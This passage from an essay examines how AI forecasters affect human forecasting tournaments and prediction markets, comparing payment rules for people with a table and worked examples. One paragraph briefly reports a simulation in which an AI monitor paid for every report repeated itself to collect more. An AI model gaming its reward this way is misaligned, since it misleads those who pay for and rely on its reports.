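| Summer 2025 | 551 | 51 |
| Fall 2025 | 539 | 42 |
| Spring 2026 | 1,130 | 54 |

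The number of entrants doubled in the spring, when AI forecasters were improving quickly, so bots did not drive people away in general. The number of regulars hardly changed. But prediction markets became much more popular over the same period, and entries might have risen further without bots. A platform could test this by letting bots answer a random half of its questions and comparing how many people answer each half.

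The Cup's $5,000 pool covers at most 100 prizes of the $50 minimum for 1,130 forecasters, so money can't be the main reason people enter. Bots can't win those prizes, so they mostly don't reduce this reward. Skilled traders on exchanges have more to lose. Astral Codex Ten predicts that if AI keeps improving, their profits will disappear and bots will compete for sports fans' money.

Reputation is at greater risk than prize money, since a bot that can't win the prize can still finish first. But someone who enters to become a paid forecaster mainly needs to beat other people. An extra AI forecaster takes the same number of peer points from everyone on a question, so it doesn't change the order of the people who answered the same questions. The greater danger is that the paid work disappears. Astral Codex Ten says a team of human superforecasters costs tens of thousands of dollars and takes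 several weeks, while the AI forecast about colds cost $8 and took five minutes. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, says it uses AI throughout its work but always keeps people involved in forecasts for clients.

Many people forecast because they enjoy it, and AI will probably weaken this motive the least. The head of FutureSearch estimates in Asterisk (2026) that sports betting accounts for about 90% of the money traded on Kalshi. He also built Google's current internal prediction market and filled it with entertaining questions to attract users.

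People who forecast for enjoyment don't always choose the questions that matter most. Kalshi's weekly markets on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations in 2021 attracted an average of only $8,000 each. One of them gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass a certain level. A week later, the Omicron variant arrived and cases passed that level. Neglected questions like these have few human contributors for AI forecasters to drive away, and a cheap AI forecast may be better than none.

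### How could a platform pay people?

A platform that wants to keep human forecasters can change what it pays for. Five possible payment rules differ in cost and in how they can fail.

| Rule | Who pays | What it rewards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prize pools for people and bots | A sponsor, who funds both pools | Beating other people | People can secretly submit AI answers |
| Payment for improving the combined forecast | Whoever wants the forecast | Information that others lack | Forecasters with the same information are hard to pay fairly |
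| A flat fee for people | A sponsor, even when the answers add nothing | Taking part | People can copy the market price and collect the fee |
| Labels on bots | The platform, which has to check accounts | Honesty about automation | Owners can hide bots behind personal accounts |
| A delay before bots may answer | Readers, who wait for the AI forecasts | Answering early | People can run an AI forecaster during the delay |

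Separate prize pools protect people's prizes only if bots stay out of the human pool. The most successful bot makers in Metaculus' fall 2025 contest spent about $1.40 per question on AI, so running a bot on fifty Cup questions at that rate would cost $70. Labeling bots has the same problem when bots can't win prizes, because an owner who labels a bot honestly gives up the chance to win money.

Prizes for finishing first can also weaken the incentive to forecast honestly. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) shows that no contest can always make honesty the strictly best choice if chance plays no part in picking the winner. It proposes a lottery that gives more accurate forecasters a better chance of winning.

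**Payment for improvement** fits the problem best in principle, because a person who copies an AI forecaster adds nothing and should earn nothing. Chen and colleagues simulated a market in which a sponsor paid an AI monitor to report evidence. Paying for every report led the monitor to repeat itself, and the market wrongly settled an average of 2.22 contracts per run, compared with 0.80 when the sponsor paid only for new evidence.

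But credit is hard to divide. Suppose a platform starts at 50%, two AI forecasters each spend $8 on research, and both say 80%. If the platform pays each one for the difference its own forecast made, neither earns anything, because the combined forecast would still be 80% without it. If the platform instead splits the money equally among accounts, an owner who submits the same forecast from two accounts gets two-thirds of it.

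*Probabilistic Prediction Markets with Intermittent Contributions* (2025) lists four properties that a payment rule might have: honest forecasts earn the most, the rule pays out exactly what it takes in, it treats everyone alike, and no forecaster earns more because another one improved. Any rule that pays for each forecaster's contribution to the combined forecast has to give up at least one of these.

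One compromise is to pay forecasters partly for their own accuracy and partly for the improvement in the combined forecast. *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) proposes a version in which a client posts a question and pays for improvements to the client's forecast. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) suggests a similar rule for tournaments, which would give people a reason to share what they know. In a crowd of a thousand, though, each person changes the combined forecast so little that most of their reward for improving it would come from other people's work.

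**A flat fee** pays people to take part, and a platform can ask for some effort in return. Chakravorti and colleagues gave each person $25 to trade in each market, so no one had to risk their own money, and people could keep their winnings only if they made at least three trades. Paying the 54 regulars in the spring Cup $25 for each of about fifty questions would cost roughly $67,500, more than 13 times the prize pool.

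A delay on AI trades gives people first access to the reward, but they can claim it without any knowledge of their own. In the earlier subsidised market, the first trader to move the price to 80 cents had an expected profit of $19.30. A person could buy an $8 AI forecast during the delay, make that trade and keep $11.30 on average. The platform would then be paying people to make trades that the bots would have made anyway.

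Paying people for beating an AI forecast removes the profit from copying it. The platform could get its own AI forecast, keep it secret until people had answered, and pay each person *b* ln(*p*/*q*), where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the person and the AI gave to what happened. Anyone who matched the AI's forecast would earn nothing. If the AI's forecast were 80% and *b* were $100, the reporter who knows that the chance is 95% would gain $17.19 if the event happened and owe $138.63 if it did not.

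Few people would risk losing $139 for an average gain of $9.40. If the platform forgave the losses, someone who knew nothing could forecast 99% every time and collect whenever the event happened. A sponsor could instead advance each person enough to cover the largest loss and let them keep what was left, but it would then be putting up $139 for information worth $9.40 to the reporter.
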